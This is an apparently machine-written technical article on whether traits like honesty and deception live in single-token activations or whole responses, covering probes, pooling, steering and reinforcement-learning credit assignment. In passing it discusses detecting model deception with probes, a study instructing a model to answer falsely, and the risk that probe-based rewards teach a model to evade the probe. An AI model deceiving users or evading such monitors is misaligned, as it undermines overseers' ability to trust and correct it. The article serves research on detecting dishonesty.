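# Are behavioral traits represented token by token or only over a whole response? Response-level training and token-level control of language models

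## Tokens, activations, and three ways a trait could be represented

Large language models are neural networks that write text one small piece at a time. People ascribe behavioral traits, such as honesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), to whole responses or to a model in general. Developers mostly train for these traits by judging whole responses, but the internal states that researchers measure and alter belong to single pieces of text. It is an open question whether a trait is present in all of those states, in a few of them, or only in the response as a whole. The answer affects how well anyone can detect dishonesty from a model's internals or suppress it.

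### How a transformer writes a response

The unit of text is the token, a word or part of a word. The standard architecture for language models is the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe step by step. Given the text so far, a transformer computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next position. The probability of a complete text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes as

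P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

In this procedure, the model never chooses a whole response at once. A tendency to deceive has to act through individual next-token choices, although the computation for each choice can use everything before it.

The model converts each token to a vector, which is a list of 512 numbers in the original 2017 transformer and several thousand in many later models. The vector passes through a stack of layers, from a dozen to a hundred or so, and each layer adds its output to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one token and one layer. An 80-layer model produces about 16,000 activations over a 200-token response, and a researcher could examine any of them.

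Most of the work in a layer happens separately at each token. The exception is attention, which moves information between tokens. At each token the layer multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The key works like an index entry and the value like the content filed under it. To update token *i*, the layer compares that token's query *q* with the key *k* of every token *j* up to and including *i*, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values *v* in those proportions:

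weightᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), outputᵢ = Σⱼ weightᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where *d* is the length of the key vectors. A mask blocks all later tokens, so the activation at token 40 can depend on tokens 1 to 40 and never on token 41. If an early activation carries information about a lie that comes later, it does so because the context makes the lie likely or because the model has already settled on it.

As the program generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and later tokens draw on them. In *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper on which parts of a language model could count as a mind, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) write that in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. They also describe a finding by Lindsey and colleagues, in which a Claude model had to continue a couplet whose first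 line ended in "grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" was already active at the line break, and attention carried it forward to the end of the second line, where the model wrote that word.

### Judging whole responses, reading single tokens

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train for traits, a reward model scores responses according to human preferences. The classical method treats the entire response as one action and computes one reward for it, as *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) explains. A reward, preference or label that applies to a whole response is a response-level signal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when a long text earns a single final reward, it is hard to know which tokens deserve the credit or the blame. Training does change the probability of each token,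 through a rule called the policy gradient, but all of those changes are based on the same reward for the whole response. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) calls this a "structural mismatch" between the level of the supervision and the level of the optimization.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the method to studies of whether a layer's activations revealed properties such as syntactic category or sentence length. Researchers now also use probes to detect deception and sycophancy. The usual probe is linear, and its score is the dot product *θ · a* of a learned vector *θ* and an activation *a*.

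One simple way to get *θ* is to subtract the average activation without the behavior from the average activation with it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use this vector as a probe to detect the behavior and also to steer the model, which means pushing its output toward the behavior. They steer by adding the vector to the residual stream while the model runs. They scale the vector so that one unit moves the average honest activation exactly onto the average deceptive one.

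A probe gives one score per token, but a monitor has to reach a verdict on a response. Pooling is the rule that turns many token scores or activations into one. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, write out the common choices for a text of *S* tokens:

- mean pooling: (1/S) Σ θ · aₛ
- maximum pooling: the largest of θ · a₁, …, θ · a_S
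- last-token pooling: θ · a_S

Some probes instead learn from data how much weight to give each token. For a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. Maximum pooling requires scoring each token first, because the result is the highest token score.

The choice of pooling method can change which of two responses is ranked as more dishonest. Suppose a probe for dishonesty scores two responses of ten tokens each. Response A has nine tokens at 0.1 and one at 0.9, while response B has ten tokens at 0.2. Mean pooling ranks B as more dishonest, at 0.20 against 0.18. Maximum pooling ranks A as more dishonest, at 0.9 against 0.2. Last-token pooling ranks A higher if the 0.9 falls on the final token, and otherwise ranks B higher, at 0.2 against 0.1. If A is accurate medical advice with one invented dosage, maximum pooling gives the more useful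 ranking. If A's high score comes from a harmless mention of the word "lie" and B is evasive throughout, mean pooling does. The scores alone are not enough to tell these cases apart. Response length also affects the mean. Ten more tokens at 0.1 would lower A's mean to 0.14 without changing its maximum.

Researchers usually summarize a probe's performance by its AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it requires no threshold, but the pooling rule can change that order. If human labelers call A dishonest and B honest, the maximum orders this pair correctly and the mean orders it incorrectly, even though the probe and the activations are the same.

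### Local, persistent or distributed

Activations could carry a trait in three broad ways. In a local representation, the trait is carried only by tokens where it matters for the text, such as the invented dosage and perhaps the words just before it. In a persistent representation, every token of the response carries the trait, including punctuation. In a distributed representation, an observer can recover the trait only by combining activations from several tokens.

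| | Probe at one token | Probe on the mean | Steering at a few tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Works where the trait matters, near chance elsewhere | Works, but weakens as irrelevant tokens pile up | Large effect at the relevant tokens, little at others |
| Persistent | Works at any token, even a neutral one | Works, usually better than any single token | Limited effect, since the untouched tokens still carry the trait |
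| Distributed | Near chance at every token | Works if the pieces add up, fails if the trait lies in how tokens relate | Little effect, since no few tokens carry the trait |

Suppose each token's probe score is random noise with standard deviation σ, plus a shift δ at the *k* tokens out of *n* that carry the trait. A probe at one relevant token separates dishonest from honest text by δ/σ. Averaging over all the tokens shrinks the shift to kδ/n and the noise to σ/√n, so the mean separates them by kδ/(σ√n). The mean therefore separates them better than a single relevant token only when *k* is larger than √n, which means more than ten tokens in a response of 100. This assumes the noise is independent across tokens. Neighboring tokens share most of their context, so averaging helps less in practice.

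The same arithmetic shows that a faint signal present at every token could easily be mistaken for one that exists only when spread across the response. If the trait shifts activations by 0.2σ at each of 100 tokens and the noise is bell-shaped, a probe at one token reaches an AUROC of about 0.56, which many experimenters would dismiss as chance. A probe on the mean of the 100 tokens reaches about 0.92. A large gain from pooling is therefore weak evidence that a trait exists only in the aggregate.

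A trait can also be spread over the text without being spread over the activations. For example, a response can mislead through its choice of facts even though every sentence is true. Attention can combine information from all of those sentences at a later token, and the activation there could represent that the response as a whole is misleading. The representation is distributed in the strict sense only if the model never combines this information at any single token.

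Attention also means that a lasting behavior may not have a representation that persists at every token. A model can store a fact about a situation in the keys and values of an early token and retrieve it only at a later token where it is needed. A probe at the tokens in between may find nothing, even though the information is still available and will affect what the model writes later.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, derived vectors for 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that the vectors tracked the emotion relevant at the current token, not any character's lasting mood. When a passage described one person as calm and another as upset and later referred back to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion became active again at the reference.

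The team then looked for a persistent signal directly. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character's emotion was openly expressed, hidden, or irrelevant. On held-out dialogues it identified the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents its scores were very low, and the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of its training data. If a lasting state exists, they suggest, it is either nonlinear or implicit in the stored keys and values. A failed search with one kind of probe cannot rule out a persistent signal. Emotions are also not behavioral traits, though the team expects that many of their findings may carry over to other concepts.

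Even a probe that works at a neutral token does not prove that a trait persists throughout a response. In Bajwa and Poesio's training data for deception, a system prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive, and the response that follows is the same true statement in both cases, cut off a few words before its end. The probes use activations only from those identical words, and most of them distinguish the two conditions almost perfectly. But the words come just before the point where a deceptive model would have to start lying, so deception would be relevant there even if it were represented only locally. The activations may also just carry a trace of the instruction. On role-playing scenarios in which the answers themselves differed, the best AUROC fell to about 0.71.

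The token just before a response can also carry information about the response that follows. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, emotion scores at the colon that opens the assistant's turn correlated at 0.87 with the average over the response, though the test covered only eight prompts and 20 tokens of each response. *Don't Ask* (2026) likewise reports that probes fitted to response averages can still predict something about the coming response from a single header token. Some studies therefore take both readings, including *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), which measures vectors for sycophancy, evil and dishonesty at the last token of the prompt and as an average over the response.

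The steering predictions need similar caution because changing an activation at one token also changes the keys and values that higher layers compute from it, which can affect every later token. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and steered only at the tokens that named some of them. On an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, a vector for "blissful" raised those activities by 212 points on average and one for "hostile" lowered them by 303, so steering at a few tokens changed a later choice. To tell a local representation from a persistent one, an experimenter would also have to steer at an equal number of irrelevant tokens and compare the effects.

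### Decodable, used, constitutive

People discussing probes often conflate three claims. The first is that a probe can decode a trait from an activation. The second is that the model uses that activation to produce its behavior. The third, and strongest, is that having the trait is the same thing as having that activation.

A good AUROC on new text supports only the claim that the trait can be decoded. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it has any causal role. Probing can even overstate availability, since a probe may do well by memorizing which words go with which label.

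Showing that a model uses the information a probe detects requires an intervention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test by Elazar and colleagues that deletes the direction a probe relies on from the activations and measures how much the model's performance changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a finer version on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, which they told to answer wrongly when judging statements true or false. They split its activations into thousands of learned components, called features, and ranked them by their weight in a truth probe and separately by their influence on the answer. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were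 removed. Removing features that were important only in the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

Whether a model uses the information in its activations can also vary from token to token. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, it found tokens from which a probe could decode the count, but replacing their activations with those from another image no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, replacing activations changed the answer even at tokens where probes recovered little. Probe accuracy at each token therefore doesn't establish which tokens the model's behavior depends on.

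A feature that the model uses may still not represent the trait. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features that ranked high on both lists, the model switched 86 of 800 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way, and it became no more accurate. The features therefore controlled which word the model produced rather than whether it was honest.

Whether any activation could constitute honesty depends partly on what a trait is. Beckmann and Butlin contrast two views of mental states that can also be applied to traits. For interpretationists, a system has a belief or desire if attributing it predicts the system's behavior well enough. A model that reliably misleads people for gain is therefore dishonest even if no probe detects it, and a high probe score at one token is at most a symptom. Representationalists also look for an internal representation that plays the right role in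 producing the behavior, so for them the misleading behavior alone doesn't settle whether the model is dishonest. Someone would still have to find the representation behind it, which could be an activation at one token or something the model assembles from many.

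## How a reward for a whole response changes the model at each token

A single reward at the end of a response produces, on average, a separate training signal for each token. Rewarding only whole responses therefore doesn't imply that the model will learn traits only as properties of whole responses. The signal is noisy, however, and doesn't determine where the model will represent a trait.

### From one reward to a push on every token

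Let π(y | x) be the probability that a model with weights θ writes response *y* to prompt *x*, and let R(x, y) be the reward. The aim of training is a high expected reward,

J(θ) = Σ_y π(y | x) R(x, y).

The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. The reward for a given text doesn't depend on the weights, so only π contributes. Since ∇π = π ∇ log π,

∇J = Σ_y π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) = E[R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)],

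where E is an average over responses that the model itself writes. A developer can therefore estimate the gradient by sampling responses and scoring them. The probability of a response is a product of next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and

∇J = E[Σ_t R(x, y) ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)],

where y_<t stands for the tokens before token *t*. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Williams published in 1992. Every token's gradient has the same multiplier. If an honest response earns a reward of 1, training makes its commas more likely in their contexts along with its facts.

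In practice, trainers subtract a baseline *b*, such as the average reward for the prompt, and use R − b as the multiplier. This difference is called the response's advantage. Subtracting the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, for a reason that *ResT* (2025) sets out in two lines. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so

Σ_a π(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σ_a ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

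Any multiplier that doesn't depend on which token the model picks therefore contributes nothing on average.

### What remains after averaging over continuations

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe text generation as a sequence of decisions. The state *s* is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action *a* is the next token, and the reward is zero until the token that ends the response, which earns all of R. They define three quantities:

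- V(s), the expected reward when the model continues from *s*
- Q(s, a), the expected reward when it adds token *a* and then continues
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage of that token

Now fix the text up to and including one token, and average over every way the model might finish the response. The multiplier R averages to Q(s, a). V(s) doesn't depend on the token picked, so subtracting it changes nothing, and the gradient becomes

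∇J = E[Σ_t A(s_t, a_t) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)].

The expected signal at each token is thus that token's own advantage. If every possible next token leads to the same expected reward, Q equals V for all of them and the expected signal is zero. In any single response, though, such a token still gets the multiplier R − b, which is pure noise for that token.

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) presents a related theorem. If individual tokens have true but unknown rewards, a response-level reward model gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient those rewards would produce. The theorem is weaker than the title's claim, because an unbiased estimate can still need an impractical number of samples.

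### A two-token example

A simple example is a model that writes two-word responses. The first word is "Well" or "So", and the second is "true" or "false". Each option has probability 0.5, and the second choice doesn't depend on the first. The reward is 1 if the second word is "true" and 0 otherwise.

A model's raw score for each possible next token is called a logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026) show in *Token-Level Policy Optimization* that the expected gradient for a token's logit is the token's probability, π(a), times its advantage. For "true" this is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. For "Well" it is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, because the expected reward is 0.5 whichever word comes first.

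With a baseline of 0.5, the four possible responses give these gradients:

| Response | R − b | Gradient for "Well" | Gradient for "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well, true | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Well, false | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| So, true | +0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| So, false | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |

In any one response, the irrelevant word "Well" gets as large a push as the decisive word "true". Across responses, the pushes on "true" all have the same sign, while those on "Well" vary in sign and mostly cancel. After 100 responses, the average push on "Well" is typically around 0.025, a tenth of the push on "true".

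A token can receive credit without being true or false. Suppose the model now writes "true" with probability 0.8 after "Well" and 0.2 after "So". The expected gradient for "Well" rises to 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15, close to the 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for "true" after "Well". If later training makes "true" certain after both openings, the advantage of "Well" falls back to zero. A token's credit therefore depends on what the model is likely to write next, and it shifts as the model changes.

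Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, estimated such effects in a 7-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems. They swapped a token for the model's most likely alternative, sampled 32 continuations from each version, and compared how often the two sets reached the right answer. Swapping early tokens changed accuracy considerably, but swapping late ones barely changed it. By the end of a solution, the model has already written most of what determines the answer. The result may not apply to honesty, since a lie that depends on one late word could show the opposite pattern.

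Trainers can reduce the noise by training a second network to estimate V at every token. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) describes the usual compromise, in which a parameter λ sets how much weight to give observed rewards over the network's estimates. Observed rewards are unbiased but vary a lot, while the estimates are steadier but may be wrong. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), Zheng, Lin and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team left such networks out because they found no general and scalable way to make the networks reliable.

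### How later words shape earlier activations

So far the gradient has concerned which words the model picks. It also changes the activations behind those picks, including activations at much earlier tokens. Let *h_t* be an activation at token *t*, below the top layer. Later tokens read it through attention, so the probability of every later word can depend on it. If *Â* is the response's advantage, the gradient at this activation is

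Â ∂ log π(y_{t+1}) / ∂h_t + Σ_{k>t+1} Â ∂ log π(y_k) / ∂h_t.

The first term comes from the next word, and the sum from all the words after it. This gradient is a vector in activation space, which is one link between training and steering.

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev et al., 2026) describes two routes by which an early activation can affect later text. The first is through attention, and gradients can flow back along it. The second is through the token the model picks. Picking a token is a discrete choice with no gradient, so credit for effects along this route has to come from the reward.

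In the two-token example, the model computes its logits for the second word at the position of the first word, while attending to the prompt. The gradient for "true" can therefore flow back into activations at the prompt tokens, including the last one, where the model chooses between "Well" and "So". Training can change that last activation even though on average it favors neither first word. A probe on the last prompt token might then detect honesty before the response begins.

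Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much this backward flow matters in ordinary next-token training. Early activations could be useful later because the model computes something at one token specifically to help with later ones ("pre-caching"), or because whatever helps predict the next token also happens to help later ("breadcrumbs"). To separate these explanations, they trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at one position sends no gradient to activations at earlier positions.

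In the artificial task, a small transformer received a random number at each position and usually had to output that same number. With probability *p*, it instead had to output a sum of sines computed from the previous ten numbers. A model with few layers does best if it computes each sine as the number arrives and stores it. At *p* = 0.01, each stored value had about a 90% chance of never being needed. The normally trained model stored the sines anyway, and linear probes could read them. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

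The result was weaker for natural language. A normally trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic version reached 3.40, and a version with no access to earlier tokens reached 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier activations therefore came as a by-product of predicting the next word. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The experiments probably understate how much large models prepare for later tokens in long responses, because they used models that are tiny by current standards and sequences of only 64 tokens.

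A signal at one token can also affect all the others in a simpler way. Wu and colleagues note that a transformer uses the same weights at every position. An update that makes "true" more likely in one place therefore changes the computation everywhere, and any effect at irrelevant tokens can persist as long as it doesn't lower the reward.

### How a change in a response divides among its tokens

A common measure of how far training has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model π and a reference model ρ, usually the model before training. Over whole responses it is the average of log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] when π writes the responses. Both probabilities are products over tokens, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum over tokens. Averaging each term over the next token, with the preceding text held fixed, gives a KL divergence between two next-token distributions.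 The total is therefore

KL(π ‖ ρ) = E[Σ_t KL(π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ ρ(· | x, y_<t))],

with the preceding text again written by π.

If training raises the probability of "true" in the two-token example from 0.5 to 0.9 and doesn't change the first word's probabilities, the divergence is 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. All of it comes from the second token. A model that shifts an even choice to about 54:46 at each of 100 tokens also diverges by 0.37 nats. The total for a whole response therefore doesn't show whether training made a large change at one token or small changes at many, so researchers have to compare the models token by token. Deng and colleagues, for instance, found that late in their training run, over 99% of tokens changed in probability by less than 0.06 after an update.

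The formula also covers only output probabilities. In the two-token example, the divergence at the first token is zero even if training has changed the activation the model uses to pick that token.

### Training methods compared by the unit they judge

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses, with a target for every token. The gradient for the target token's logit is one minus the token's current probability, so it is close to zero for tokens that are already very likely. This signal is specific to each token, but it doesn't mark which tokens are honest. An unlikely adjective gets as large a gradient as an equally unlikely admission of error.

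Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of responses in which a person or model has preferred one. It raises the preferred response's probability relative to a reference model and lowers the other's:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺) / ρ(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻) / ρ(y⁻)]),

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ the other one, σ the logistic function and β a constant. The gradient has a single coefficient for the pair, with a plus sign for every token of y⁺ and a minus sign for every token of y⁻. If both responses open with the same words, those terms cancel exactly, and training acts only from the first difference onward. Two versions of the same medical advice that differ in one dosage therefore give a far more local signal than two unrelated answers.

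Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that DPO can also be interpreted token by token. In their derivation, β log [π(a | s) / ρ(a | s)] acts as an implicit reward for each token. At the optimum, it equals the token's true reward plus the change in expected future value. They illustrated this by taking a summary of a post about a job offer and changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry level to management. The implicit rewards changed at the two false details and barely anywhere else. They called the evidence qualitative, and it came from a handful of examples.

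Even a perfect version of this result wouldn't uniquely identify which tokens make a response good. Rafailov and colleagues' proof relies on the fact that different token rewards can produce identical preferences. For example, moving some reward from one token to an earlier one doesn't change the response's total. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes later variants of DPO that make the credit for each token explicit.

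Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and computes an advantage for each, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, each success has an advantage of 0.58 and the failure has an advantage of −1.73. Every token in the failed response gets −1.73, including those in accurate sentences.

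One part of GRPO does differ between tokens. Trainers usually make several updates from one batch of responses, so the model being updated is slightly newer than the one that generated them. GRPO corrects for this at each token with the ratio of the token's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. It also clips the ratio, which limits how far a single batch can move the model.

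In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that this correction is applied at the wrong level, because the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward. Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole response. Simply multiplying the token ratios would give unmanageable values, since a 1% difference at each of 1,000 tokens compounds to a factor of about 21,000. GSPO therefore takes their geometric mean, and it clips whole responses. It discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but still learned more efficiently than GRPO did.

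Later work weakened the argument from matching units. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, which shares its first author with the GSPO paper, showed that the token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the response-level one. If each token's ratio is 1 + δ_t with δ_t small, then

Π(1 + δ_t) ≈ 1 + Σ δ_t,

and the two objectives have nearly the same gradient. The approximation fails when the new model has moved too far from the old one, or when the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute different probabilities. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) then trained a GSPO-style method with and without the response-level ratios, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. Clipping may thus account for most of GSPO's benefit.

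*HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for treating a long chain of reasoning as a single unit, and proposes using segments longer than a token but shorter than the whole response. Despite its name, Lin and colleagues' Token-Level Policy Optimization (TEPO) resembles GSPO in spreading a group reward over all tokens and using a response-level ratio. Its token-level part is a penalty on changes at tokens where the advantage is positive and entropy is falling, meaning that the model is becoming more certain. On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 44.0% with TEPO, 42.3% with GSPO and 41.5% with GRPO.

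| Method | What the trainer judges | Multiplier on a token's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Nothing, as every token of an example is a target | 1 |
| DPO | A pair of responses | One coefficient for the pair, with opposite signs for the two responses |
| GRPO | A response against its group | The response's advantage × the token's own ratio |
| GSPO | A response against its group | The response's advantage × one ratio for the response |
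| TEPO | A response against its group | As in GSPO, plus a penalty at selected tokens |

These comparisons measure stability and accuracy, mostly in mathematics. None of them tests whether using a finer or coarser method changes how many activations represent a trait.

### Rewarding particular passages with probes

A more direct way to localize the signal is to find the relevant passage and reward the model for what it does there. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this for factual errors in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, using probes on the model's own activations. One probe marked which tokens belonged to a checkable claim, and a second estimated whether the claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it in a separate context. Two more probes then scored the retraction or correction. The reward was that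 score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance.

The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 points, 35 came from the model writing more accurately after corrections were inserted into its text, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Only 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors by itself. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per response, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't reduce errors by saying less.

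The trained model's next-token probabilities moved 10% to 20% further from the original's on false claims than on supported ones, though this varied widely between training runs. The training was therefore only mildly selective. One reason may be that the probes select the passage but the reward is for the entire retraction or correction, which leaves the usual problem of identifying which tokens in that short text contributed to the score.

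Rewarding a model according to a probe can also teach it to evade the probe. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't raise its score just by changing its own activations. They found no sign of evasion but said that longer training might produce it. Their study concerns false statements made for any reason, so a reward for honesty would need probes that can distinguish lies from mistakes.

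Rewarding individual passages instead of the whole response mainly improves the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio. If the passage rewards add up to the response reward, the expected gradient is the same under both methods. But a passage-level penalty for an invented dosage affects only the tokens up to and including the dosage, while a response-level penalty also affects every accurate sentence after it. If the passage rewards don't add up to the response reward, the developer is training for a different goal.

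### One reward, several possible representations

The reward depends only on the text, so two networks that give every response the same probability earn the same reward on average. For example, two models might both answer a question honestly in 20 tokens, where only one token could have made the answer a lie. The first model represents honesty only when it picks that token, while the second represents it throughout the response. Both earn the same reward, but a probe at an unrelated comma would detect honesty only in the second. Which model training produces depends on the starting network and the training examples.

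A reward or loss can cover more or less text than the representations it shapes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked features in a model's activations as rewards for mathematics answers rose. The features that strengthened along with the reward mostly fired at paragraph breaks, newlines and the boundaries between reasoning steps. The average strength of one paragraph-break feature correlated with the reward at 0.93. This suggests that training on whole responses can strengthen features that are active at only a few tokens, though it doesn't prove that the reward caused the change, and formatting is not a trait like honesty. In Wu and colleagues' artificial task, a loss at each token taught the model to store values long before it needed them.

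A transformer computes the probabilities for each word at a single position, so any information that decides between an honest word and a dishonest one must be present at that position. If one word makes a response a lie, the trait can't be strictly distributed across the response. But a summary can be slanted by slight biases in hundreds of word choices, and then no single activation has to represent the slant as a whole.

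## Comparing output probabilities token by token

The divergence between a trained model and the original model is a sum over tokens, so researchers can look for the positions that contribute most by running both models on the same text and comparing their next-token probabilities at every position. This method requires no probe and no assumption about how activations encode a trait, but it detects only changes that affect the output probabilities.

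### How many positions change

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, applied the method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The trained model solved problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 32 times each. The team then computed both models' next-token distributions, *p* and *q*, along those solutions and measured the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence:

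JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2.

Unlike the KL divergence, the JS divergence is symmetric. It also can't exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. If training raises the probability of "true" from 0.5 to 0.9 in the two-word example, the JS divergence is 0.10, which is also the team's cutoff for a high divergence.

The team studied SimpleRL, which was trained with GRPO, and DAPO, which was trained with a variant of GRPO that has a looser upper limit on each update and no penalty for moving away from the original model. The divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions under SimpleRL and more than 83% under DAPO. The limits on updates explain some of this sparsity. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a tighter upper limit in DAPO led to fewer changed positions, but the largest changes were larger.

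The main figures cover only the most likely tokens that together reach 70% probability, because the program sampled only from those. If the same token has at least a 70% probability under both models, this cutoff makes the divergence zero, even if training lowered the token's probability from 99% to 75%. The team found the same sparsity with estimates of the full distributions, so the cutoff doesn't explain it. But a near-zero divergence at most tokens doesn't rule out a weak, widespread change. Shifting a choice between two tokens from 50:50 to 54:46 gives a JS divergence of only 0.0008, and a trait could consist of hundreds of such shifts.

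Where the probabilities changed substantially, training mostly reordered words that were already likely. The trained model's top choice was among the original model's top three over 80% of the time under DAPO and over 90% under SimpleRL. The word alone didn't determine whether the probabilities changed much. "The" was one of the most frequent words at positions with large changes, but most of its occurrences were at positions that barely changed.

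On average, the divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly near the end. The team links the early peak to choosing an approach and the late rise to formatting the answer and stopping. Individual responses varied widely, with large changes scattered throughout.

Supervised fine-tuning of the same model changed many more positions and raised the divergence across the whole response. But its 42,000 training examples came from a dataset of another model's reasoning, so the unfamiliar style may explain part of the difference. *The Imitation Game* (2026) also found that GRPO altered far fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning. It checked how the original model ranked each token the trained model wrote, and attributed many of the shifts from supervised fine-tuning to content and presentation rather than reasoning. But supervised training doesn't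 always change many positions. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) studied chat models trained with supervised examples and human feedback, and found changes at only a small fraction of positions, mostly in stylistic words such as transitions and safety disclaimers.

### Swapping tokens between two models

The Qwen team tested whether the changed positions matter by having one model write a solution while the other supplied occasional tokens. At each position, they computed the JS divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. If it was above a threshold, they sampled the next token from the second model, and otherwise from the first. When SimpleRL supplied tokens to the original model on AIME 2024, the threshold was 0.03, which is roughly the divergence between a 50:50 and a 74:26 split between two tokens.

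The original model alone solved 8.2% of the 2024 problems. With about 38 tokens per response from SimpleRL, or 3.86% of the text, it solved over 25%, roughly SimpleRL's own level. Conversely, about 29 tokens from the original model were enough to lower SimpleRL's score to 8%. These counts exclude swaps that left the token unchanged. The token came from SimpleRL at about 75 positions per response, but around half the time it was the same one the original model had picked.

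| Problems | Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens swapped per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Original | SimpleRL | 38 (3.86%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Original | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Original | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Original | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
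| AIME 2025 | Original | SimpleRL | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Original | 31 (4.73%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | Original | DAPO | 230 (6.47%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Original | 181 (9.89%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

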